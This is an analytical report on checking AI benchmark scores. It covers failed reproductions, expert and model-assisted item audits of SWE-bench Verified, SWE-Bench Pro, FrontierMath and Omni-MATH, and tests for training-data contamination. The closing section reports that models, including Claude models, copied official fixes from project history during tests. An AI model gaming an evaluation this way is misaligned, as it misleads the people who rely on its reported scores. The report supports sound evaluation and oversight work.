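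The 33% therefore can't confirm OpenAI's 25.2%, which came from a different model on the uncorrected problems. But it shows that Epoch AI's first result depended heavily on the test conditions, and makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to a weaker released model. The budget probably explains much of the gap and the change of model some of the rest. The effect of the scaffold is the main unknown. OpenAI could settle the question by running the December model on Epoch AI's setup or by publishing the December logs.

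### What a failed reproduction proves

A failed reproduction proves that the re-run did not produce the announced score under its own conditions. In April 2025 that was useful to people buying access to o3. Anyone who expected it to solve a quarter of such problems in an ordinary setup would have been disappointed, and Epoch AI's figure was the better guide to the performance they would get.

The re-run did not prove that OpenAI's December figure was false, because that figure was for a different model with a much larger budget, and nobody outside the company could recreate those conditions. The claim was unconfirmed, partly because OpenAI had left out the details needed to test it.

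A different score is stronger evidence when the checker can rule out the usual causes. Suppose a company reports 71% on 500 tasks and publishes its scaffold and settings. An outside checker first reproduces three well-established scores to within a point, then runs the same version of the model five times and gets between 61% and 63%, with two tasks crashing in each run. Two tasks are worth 0.4 points, and the runs barely vary, so neither crashes nor chance can explain a gap of 9 points. Either the company's number is wrong or its description leaves out something important, such as the fact that it reported the best of many runs, but the checker can't tell which from the re-run alone.

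Re-running a test can also produce a higher score than the company reported. CAIS gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score 3.3 points higher than Anthropic had, and nobody would take that as a sign of dishonesty. A different scaffold or chance can just as easily make the new score lower.

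## Checking the questions, answers and grading for errors

Re-running a test repeats any mistakes in its questions, answer key or grader. Finding those mistakes takes an item audit.

### How an item audit works

The auditor first chooses which items to review. A random sample can be used to estimate the share of faulty items in the whole benchmark. Reviewing only the items that good models fail finds more faults per hour, because a wrong answer key makes good models fail. But the fault rate among those items will usually be higher than in the benchmark as a whole, and the auditor will miss items that models pass when they shouldn't.

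Running the reference solutions through the grader is worthwhile before paying experts. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, did this for DeepSWE, a set of 113 coding tasks from the startup Datacurve. All 113 reference solutions failed on the first run. Kim suspected the setup rather than the tasks, and found that a missing software plugin had stopped every test from starting. With the plugin installed, four reference solutions still failed their own tests, even when Kim ran each one alone. The check took under an hour and cost less than a dollar. It doesn't show whether a bad task, an unreliable test or a software change caused the four failures, but those tasks shouldn't count until someone finds out.

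Several experts then review each item without seeing one another's verdicts. For a question with a short answer, they should solve it before looking at the answer key, because a plausible but wrong solution can persuade a reader. For a coding task, they need to see the tests. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, suggest asking whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write from the problem description alone.

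When the experts disagree, another reviewer has to check the item, and the audit should report how often they disagreed. The auditor also records the type of each fault and, most importantly, whether it causes correct answers to be graded as wrong or incorrect ones to be accepted.

The last step is to regrade the models and publish their scores before and after. The new scores depend on whether the auditor drops the faulty tasks or repairs them. Suppose a model passes 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%, and the audit finds 80 faulty tasks, of which the model had passed 10. Dropping the faulty tasks gives 340 out of 420, or 81%. Repairing them might show that the model had solved 45 of the 80, for a score of 385 out of 500, or 77%. Dropping tasks takes less work, but it makes the test easier if the faulty tasks were also the hard ones.

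### Using models to flag suspicious items

Expert review is slow, so auditors increasingly have language models read every item and flag the doubtful ones. The model's recall is the share of faulty items it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether a coding task's tests would reject some reasonable fix. They flagged the task only if both models answered yes. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the sound tasks.

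Even a 4% false-alarm rate can make many of the flags wrong when few tasks are faulty. In a benchmark of 500 tasks with 20 faulty ones, a checker with that rate that catches about 89% of faulty tasks would raise about 18 correct flags and 19 false ones, so about half the flags would be wrong. If 100 of the 500 tasks were faulty, it would raise about 89 correct flags and 16 false ones, so about 85% would be right. An auditor doesn't know in advance how many tasks are faulty, which is one reason people have to confirm the flags.

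Precision, the share of flagged questions that are actually flawed, has varied a lot. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a method that uses statistics to find questions that unusually many models get wrong, then has a language model examine them. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had demonstrable flaws. One grader had accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". After one benchmark was corrected, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place.

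*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* used Claude Opus 4.7 to review 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 25.7% of them. To test the method, the researchers compared an earlier model's findings with three lists of known defects. Under strict matching, precision was only 41% to 58%, partly because at least one list was incomplete. The researchers checked 11 findings outside that list by hand and confirmed eight (73%). The flagged tasks are therefore a good guide to where experts should look, but the 25.7% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many tasks are broken.

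*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested how well models find faults in mathematics problems translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The models caught most faults but raised many false alarms. They were much better at spotting mismatched definitions than at judging whether a translation kept the meaning of the original problem.

The tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) sorts its findings into "confirmed", "likely" and "possible" using the model's own estimate of its confidence. According to the paper, these labels are not calibrated probabilities, so an expert still has to check even a "confirmed" fault.

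### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty items from SWE-bench. The original benchmark took real bug reports from 12 Python projects and graded each repair with tests written by the projects' own developers. OpenAI found that some of those tests rejected good repairs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and OpenAI kept 500. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one, though the new set may also have been easier in other ways.

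OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that a second audit found many remaining faults. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem an engineer reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
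|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests demand features that the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One task was to add type hints to the diagrams that a program draws of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail before the tests ran. Another task came from a change that fixed three separate bugs in a mathematics library. The tests check all three fixes, but the description covers only one of the bugs.

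The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which were ones a strong model often failed. Overly strict tests would be more common among these tasks than in the whole benchmark. If none of the 362 unreviewed tasks is faulty, 82 of the 500 are, or about 16%. If 10% of the unreviewed tasks are also faulty, the total is about 118, or 24%. The 16% is best seen as a minimum, and it is already well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated in *SWE-bench Verified*.

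Aggarwal and Hu's two models read all 500 tasks and flagged 117 (23%) for overly strict tests alone. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. This gap also helps explain why the faults mattered more over time. When models solved a third of the benchmark, most of their failures were genuine, but a model that solves nearly every sound task fails mainly on the faulty ones. Small differences between the best models may therefore depend on which of them guesses what the tests require.

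#### Regrading old answers

A low pass rate doesn't prove a task is faulty, since the task may just be hard. Aggarwal and Hu therefore collected 2,186 repairs, all from the top 30 submissions, that had failed only the tests of the fix itself and broken nothing else. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the test requirements that went beyond the task description. The new tests still had to reject the unrepaired program and accept both the original developers' fix and the repairs that had passed before.

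With the looser tests, 61% of the failed repairs passed. For example, one bug report was about a date selector that crashed when someone entered a huge year. The old test required the selector to return exactly "0-0-0", although the report didn't include that requirement.

Loosening any test lets more repairs pass, including bad ones, so Aggarwal and Hu ran a control. They made Claude loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the repairs that had failed now passed. Five tasks accounted for most of these passes. In four of them, the repairs they inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way.

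If every newly passing repair were correct, each submission would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu rightly call this an upper bound. It is still one of the best estimates of how much faulty items change a score, because it comes from regrading actual answers.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built with longer tasks from a wider range of projects. According to the benchmark's paper, *SWE-Bench Pro*, a professional software engineer reviewed every problem, clarified the description and removed ambiguous tests.

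OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. A model-based filter flagged 286 of them based on the instructions, tests and earlier attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the model's analysis. They classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%.

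Some tests contradicted the instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description asked for one space but the hidden test required two.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the audit could have missed faults in them. On the other hand, engineers who see only suspicious tasks may come to expect a fault in every one. OpenAI could have measured both effects by mixing some unflagged tasks into the reviews without telling the reviewers.

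#### Other audits of the same tasks

Outsiders had complained about the benchmark much earlier. One critic used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks and warned, the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February, that it was worse than SWE-bench Verified. The critic mainly complained that many tests were too lenient. In one task, users had to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. Another outsider audited the whole set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. This person reported the problem on the project's page and got no reply.

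Datacurve published its audit in May, when it launched DeepSWE as a competing benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random and ran ten model setups three times on each. A language model then judged whether each repair worked. The benchmark's tests had rejected correct repairs 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Those figures add up to about the one-third of attempts that Datacurve said were marked wrongly, so both seem to be shares of all attempts. If so, correct marking would have raised the average score by about 15 points. This estimate is rough because 900 attempts at 30 tasks provide much less information than attempts at 900 different tasks, and because a language model made the final judgements.

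| Auditor | What they reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 286 flagged tasks out of 731 | 27.4% of the benchmark broken |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | The same 286 tasks | 34.1% of the benchmark broken |
| Outside auditor | All 731 tasks | 15–24% unsolvable |
| Aggarwal and Hu, two models | All 731 tasks | 35% with overly strict tests |
| Datacurve, one model | Attempts at 30 random tasks | About a third of attempts marked wrongly |

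These audits used different definitions of a fault, so their results should not be averaged. Aggarwal and Hu also had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure how many of their flags on that benchmark were wrong. But all the audits found that faults were common, and it seems safe to conclude that at least 15% of the tasks were defective.

Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly to OpenAI's audit, though it had made some repairs before then. The project's public page, *SWE-bench_Pro-os*, records that Scale AI removed outdated tests, such as ones that required the year to be 2025, and others that it had never meant to include.

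#### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

OpenAI reported that the best score on the public tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, nobody could score above 70%, so the best model must have passed some of the tasks that OpenAI calls broken. The last column below gives the smallest number of these it could have passed, assuming it solved every sound task.

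| Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Broken tasks the model must have passed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (27.4%) | 531 | At least 56 |
| About 219 (30%) | 512 | At least 75 |
| 249 (34.1%) | 482 | At least 105 |

This doesn't refute the audit, because the "broken" tasks include ones with tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. OpenAI's engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30).

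Weak tests alone can't account for the whole number, since 69 is less than 105 and 30 is less than 56. The model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or vague instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, the top submissions passed 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged as too strict. A model could pass such tasks by guessing the unstated detail, perhaps from the style of the surrounding code, by remembering the original fix from training, or by copying it from the project's history.

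Broken tasks therefore don't simply put a ceiling on the score. They make it unclear what the last 10 or 20 points measure.

#### The auditors' interests

OpenAI had a stake in the reputation of SWE-Bench Pro. In an index run by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro with GPT-5.5 and between 64 and 84 on the other tests, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also published the audit in the same week it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported.

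Three facts make this less significant. Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in June, so OpenAI had less to gain in July. OpenAI also had to admit that its advice to other developers had been wrong. More importantly, outsiders had reported similar faults months earlier.

Datacurve had a more direct interest, because it was promoting a replacement, DeepSWE. It reported that DeepSWE's tests wrongly rejected only 1.1% of attempts and wrongly accepted 0.3%. But it also published its tasks, grader and full run records, which allowed Kim to find four reference solutions that failed. Those four are 3.5% of the tasks, a far smaller share than any audit found in SWE-Bench Pro, but they show why someone other than the company promoting a benchmark should check it.

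### FrontierMath

Errors in a mathematics benchmark can be harder to find than errors in software tests. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Having several experts solve all 350 problems from scratch would be extremely expensive.

By 2026, AI models had become good enough to help check benchmarks for errors. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, but promised a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores.

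The corrected version appeared on 12 June.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI changed or removed 147 of the 350 problems in total (42%). This is a share of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. It is also higher than the third that the models had initially flagged, so human review doesn't always lower the count of faults. However, the final count may include errors less serious than the "fatal" ones in the May announcement.

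According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), every model's score rose after the corrections, while the rankings stayed broadly the same. The old scores were therefore a roughly accurate guide to which model was best, but they understated how much research mathematics each model could do.

Epoch AI deserves credit for auditing its own benchmark and publishing an embarrassing number, but outsiders can't check most of the corrections because only 12 problems are public.

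### Which direction the errors push a score

The direction of the errors found in these audits mostly suggests that sponsors are not rigging their benchmarks. OpenAI commissioned SWE-bench Verified and most of FrontierMath, and the main faults in both lowered scores, including those of OpenAI's own models. A company trying to inflate its model's scores would be unlikely to pay for an answer key that marks the model's correct answers wrong.

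To establish favouritism, an auditor would have to show that the faults lowered competitors' scores more than the sponsor's. The auditor can check this by regrading every model and comparing the gains. If corrections added 2 points to the sponsor's score and 9 points to each rival's, the old version had favoured the sponsor by about 7 points. Even that could be an accident, for instance if the sponsor's engineers and the test writers happened to follow the same coding conventions. FrontierMath's roughly stable rankings are evidence against a large effect of this kind, but they don't rule out a small one.

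A change in rankings is weak evidence of favouritism when scores are close. In Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, 28 of the top 30 submissions changed rank, by up to ten places, although all their scores rose.

Other faults raise scores, and audits that start from failed tasks are poorly suited to finding them. *SWE-ABS* (2026) instead generates plausible but wrong repairs and writes tests that reject them. It strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the stronger tests rejected about 20% of the originally passing repairs from the top 30 submissions. Some of the new tests may be too strict, so the 20% figure is also uncertain.

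A submission that passed 375 of the 500 tasks would lose 75 passes if 20% of its passes were removed. Loosening the strict tests would restore about 45 at most, based on the median gain in Aggarwal and Hu's study, so its score would fall from 75% to about 69%. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so a total can be nearly right even when many individual marks are wrong.

The answer also depends on what counts as a correct repair. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the test-passing repairs by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do, because the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would. Maintainers can also refuse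 code that works but is hard to maintain, so the result doesn't show that the tests marked half the passes wrongly. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model scoring 60% can do 60% of a developer's repairs.

### When another model does the grading

When a language model marks free-form answers, an audit has to check that model as well as the questions.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, checked Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 mathematics competition problems, for errors. A mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that the usual grading could not handle, such as those that had a missing picture or asked for a proof. They called the revised set Omni-MATH-2.

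Five leading models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems. Two graders marked the answers: Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's creators had trained for the purpose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini changed the ranking and moved Google's Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest quarter of the problems, the switch changed one model's score by 12 points.

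To find out which grader was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. In 14 cases, the question or the reference answer was faulty. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it did not recognise that two expressions were equal. It once rejected an answer that differed from the reference answer only in how far a fraction had been simplified.

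The 96.4% applies only to disagreements, which were about 8% of GPT-5's answers. If the sample was typical, Omni-Judge misgraded roughly 7% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any that both graders got wrong. That error rate is still larger than the gap between many leading models' scores.

GPT-5 mini was the better grader, but it followed the answer key even when the key was wrong. In one problem, the task is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85, which is 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave the complete solution, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to trust the key.

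An auditor should check whether a company's model favours that company's other models when it acts as a grader. There was no obvious sign of this here, since OpenAI's grader ranked a Google model first. An auditor can test any grader by having a second one mark the same answers and asking experts to settle the disagreements, which costs far less than having experts mark everything.

Having experts read only the answers on which the graders disagree misses mistakes that both graders make. For 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with a picture, GPT-5 correctly responded that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong. To catch such errors, the auditor also needs experts to read a random sample of the answers on which the graders agree.

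## Testing whether the model had seen the questions

Even a flawless set of questions can produce a misleading score if the model has access to the answers. The developer can knowingly train the model on benchmark items (deliberate training), the items can enter the training data unnoticed (accidental leakage), or the model can find the answers during the test through a search tool or in files it can access (lookup).

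Deliberate training and accidental leakage happen before the test, so every faithful re-run will reproduce the inflated score. Lookup depends on the test environment, so a tester can block it and measure how far the score falls. Of the three, deliberate training is the most serious accusation and the hardest to prove.

### FrontierMath's held-out problems

If OpenAI trained a model on the FrontierMath problems it has, the model should do better on them than on equally hard problems it has never seen. Epoch AI can check this because it withholds part of the benchmark from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the questions for all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, it has the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems and neither for the other 20.

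Epoch AI has published separate scores for two OpenAI models on problems whose solutions OpenAI has ("accessible" in the table) and on those whose solutions it does not have. A positive gap means the model did better on the accessible problems. The GPT-5.4 Pro counts are the whole numbers that match Epoch AI's percentages.

| Model and tier | Accessible | Held-out | Gap in points | 95% interval | Exact test |
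|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 | −58 to −6 | p = 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 | −57 to −3 | p = 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 | −4 to +25 | p = 0.23 |

The intervals use the ordinary standard-error formula, which is rough for sets as small as 20 problems. The last column uses Fisher's exact test, which works for sets of any size. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, 5 accessible and 10 held-out. If those 15 fell at random among the 48, a split at least this unlikely would occur about 3% of the time. For GPT-5.4 Pro on Tier 4, the interval just excludes zero but the exact test gives 7%, so the result is borderline. Epoch AI described neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps as statistically significant.

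On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what training on the accessible ones would produce. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in two runs, five of which OpenAI had not seen. These three results are not independent, though, because all three models were tested on the same 48 problems and tended to solve the same ones. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that at least one earlier model had solved.

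Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". That is correct, but it is a weaker claim than saying there is evidence against over-fitting. Seeing a problem in training should not make a model much worse at it, so the most likely explanation for a large negative gap, apart from chance, is that the held-out Tier 4 problems are easier. If they are 40 points easier, a gap of −30 would be compatible with a 10-point benefit from access.

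#### How much the comparison could miss

The Tiers 1–3 gap is in the suspicious direction, and it is too uncertain to settle anything. The model solved half of the 290 problems overall, so if access made no difference, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) = 7.6 points

A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. For this comparison to have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), or 21 points. If access gave OpenAI's model a 10-point advantage, the comparison would detect it only about one time in four. On Tier 4, the true gap would have to be about 40 points for 80% power.

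A 10-point advantage on 237 of the 290 problems would add about 8 points to the headline score, enough to change the order of many leaderboards. Smaller benefits are even harder to detect. Choosing the best-scoring of ten equally good versions, as in the earlier example, might add 3 points without any training on the problems, and the held-out comparison would almost certainly miss it.

Running the model more often would make the test only slightly more sensitive. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5, which on average solved 85 of the 290 problems in one run and 101 in at least one of two runs. These figures imply that chance variation between runs accounts for about a quarter of the variance in a single run's results, and differences between problems account for the rest. If GPT-5.4 Pro behaves similarly, even unlimited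 runs would reduce the smallest detectable gap only from 21 points to about 18.

Adding held-out problems would help much more, but mathematicians take a long time to write them. With 237 accessible problems, Epoch AI would need about 1,100 held-out ones to detect a 10-point gap with 80% power. An even split would require fewer problems overall, roughly 390 in each group, but that total of about 780 is still more than twice the size of the whole benchmark.

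Readers who want a score achieved without the benefit of the solutions OpenAI has can use the held-out result alone. GPT-5.4 Pro's held-out score on Tiers 1–3 is 42%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 55%.

#### Problems OpenAI has partly seen

Even the 42% may be inflated, because OpenAI has the questions for the held-out Tiers 1–3 problems. A company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them, or train a model on new problems that use the same techniques. Its score would then rise on both groups of problems, and the gap would be small even if the benefit was large. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but the comparison couldn't rule it out, because it mainly measures the benefit of having the solutions.

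OpenAI has neither the questions nor the solutions for the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems, so prior exposure is less likely to affect that comparison, but it uses far fewer problems.

The published splits also predate the corrections Epoch AI made in June 2026. If faulty problems were more common in one group than the other, that alone could create a gap. Epoch AI could recalculate each split using only the problems it left unchanged.

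#### Rivals' models as a control

A better way to account for unequal difficulty is to also test models from companies that have no access to the problems. If the problems OpenAI can access are easier than the rest, every company's models should score higher on them. OpenAI's advantage from access would be the amount by which the difference between its scores on the two sets exceeds the same difference for its rivals.

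Epoch AI has run many rivals' models on FrontierMath but does not appear to have published their scores on the two groups separately. For example, when it compared GPT-5 Pro with Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy on Tier 4, it gave the split only for GPT-5 Pro. The rival scores below are therefore invented.

| Tiers 1–3 | Accessible | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro (published) | 52% | 42% | +10 |
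| Rival, first scenario (invented) | 45% | 36% | +9 |
| Rival, second scenario (invented) | 41% | 43% | −2 |

In the first scenario, OpenAI's excess is 1 point, and the accessible problems are probably just easier. In the second, the excess is 12 points, and OpenAI's access to the problems becomes a serious explanation.

The checker should compare the models problem by problem, as in the paired comparisons earlier. Models from different companies solve many of the same problems. Epoch AI had seen models solve 165 problems by October 2025, 140 of them in at least two of its six groups of runs. But if GPT-5.4 Pro and one rival agreed on 80% of the problems, the excess would still have a standard error of about 7 points, so even 12 points would not be conclusive. Using many rivals would reduce the noise somewhat. The main benefit of comparing problem by problem is that the result no longer depends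 on the two groups of problems being equally hard. Epoch AI could also publish these figures without revealing any problem.

A rival's total score is less informative. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 88% on the corrected Tier 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, so a model can do very well without OpenAI's access. GPT-5.5 could still have benefited from that access, because Fable 5 may be better at mathematics.

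This method is also becoming less useful as scores approach 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 98% for that model, which means it missed about one problem. When a model solves nearly every problem, its scores on seen and unseen problems can't differ much, whatever it saw in training. Future comparisons would have to use earlier models or harder problems.

#### Wrong answers as fingerprints

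Mistakes in the answer key offer another test, because a model that has memorised the key will repeat them. For the problems whose old reference answers were wrong, Epoch AI could count how often OpenAI's earlier models gave the same wrong answer, then compare the problems OpenAI could access with the held-out ones. A model would rarely match a wrong answer by luck, since FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. But it might make the same natural mistake as the problem's author, so the held-out problems are needed for comparison.

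In one reassuring case, Epoch AI found an error in the statement of a public problem and noticed that several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as misstated. The models were evidently solving the problem as written rather than repeating the published answer.

### Asking a model to recite the solution

A checker without a held-out set can try to get the model to reproduce material it should not know. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified.

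OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original developers' fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details from the models. It could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

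All three models could reproduce details of some tasks, but the published examples are not equally convincing.

The Gemini example is the strongest. Given only a task's identifier, the model produced the bug description and the exact change to a username rule in Django, a popular web framework, including the correct line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It gave the correct new condition, which also covered a missing password. A competent programmer could have guessed part of the fix from the hint, though probably not the exact code.

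Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The bug fix deleted those lines, so they come from the older version of the code. Quoting them shows that Claude had learned that version, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had seen the fix.

Verbatim recall is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how the exposure happened. The fixes are part of widely used open-source software, so a developer could easily train on them without downloading the benchmark. Models from three competing companies all recalled material, which fits accidental leakage better than a scheme by one sponsor but doesn't rule out deliberate training by any of them.

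OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model could recall, so outsiders can't use these probes to correct a score. It did report that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible, in some cases because the tests required details missing from the description. For one task, the tests required an unmentioned setting called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the approximate Django version that introduced it. If prior exposure explained all 31 successes, it would have added about 6 percentage points to a score on 500 tasks. The effect could be smaller, because a model can sometimes guess a missing detail, or larger, because exposure may also help on ordinary tasks.

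A recall probe needs a control, since repeated questioning may help a good model reconstruct a short fix it never saw. The best control is to run the same procedure on bugs fixed after the model's training ended. OpenAI didn't report such a test, but it did run its procedure on SWE-Bench Pro. Cases of apparent recall were rarer and less severe there, and no model produced a complete fix word for word, so the method does not find strong recall everywhere. Part of the difference may be that SWE-Bench Pro's fixes are longer and harder to reproduce.

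Failure to recite a solution is also weak evidence that the model never saw it. A model can learn the key idea behind a solution in training without memorizing the exact words, and a developer can train a model to refuse requests for verbatim text.

### Testing with new questions

A model can't have trained on questions written after its training ended. If a benchmark keeps adding dated tasks, a checker can compare the model's scores on tasks from before and after the cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

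Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model whose training data ends in June solves 70% of the tasks from the first half of the year and 52% of those from the second half. The later tasks might just be harder. But suppose another model, whose data ends in December, solves 71% of the tasks from that whole year and 54% of the following year's. Each model's score drops after its own cutoff, whereas harder tasks would have lowered both models' scores from the same date. This is strong evidence that exposure to the tasks raises scores, though it can't distinguish deliberate training from accidental leakage.

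The method depends on cutoff dates that companies report themselves. A company may continue training a model after the main cutoff, or release an updated version under the same name. Web access also has to be off during the test, or the model can read about the newer tasks.

Testing an undated benchmark requires parallel items, which are new questions written to match the old ones in subject, format and difficulty. In the example at the start of this report, a model scored 80% on 100 old questions and 62% on 100 new ones, and the cause of the drop was unclear. An older model can help identify the cause if its training ended before the old questions were published. Suppose it scores 50% on the old questions and 45% on the new ones. The new questions then seem to be about 5 points harder, which leaves 13 points of the newer model's 18-point drop to explain.

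That calculation combines four scores, each based on only 100 questions, so the 13-point result has a standard error of about 9 points. With 500 old and 500 new questions, the standard error would fall to about 4 points, and the same result would be convincing. The calculation also depends on the harder wording or mathematics lowering a weak model's score by about as many points as a strong model's, which may not be true. Using several older models as controls would be safer than using one.

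The people writing the new questions should work from the benchmark's description and a few examples, and should not test drafts on the suspect model. If they discard every draft the model solves, it will score lower on the new questions than on the originals even if it has never seen the benchmark.

Mathematicians already run a similar test, First Proof, which sets research problems in batches. In the second batch, according to Nature, only publicly available models could take part, which excluded Google's specialised Aletheia system and the full, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only big company to participate, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Such a test can show how a public model does on unfamiliar problems, but it can't confirm or refute a particular FrontierMath score, because the style and difficulty of the problems may differ, as may the marking.

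New questions become less useful once companies' servers have received them. Scale AI keeps part of SWE-Bench Pro private so that it can later compare scores on the private and public tasks. That comparison will work best the first time, because running it sends the private tasks to those servers.

### Finding answers copied during the test

On coding benchmarks, a model may also be able to find the official fix while it is working. SWE-Bench Pro originally gave each model a copy of the project with its full change history, including the later change that fixed the bug, and many testers also gave models web access. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve had caught Claude models reading the answer this way. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the history.

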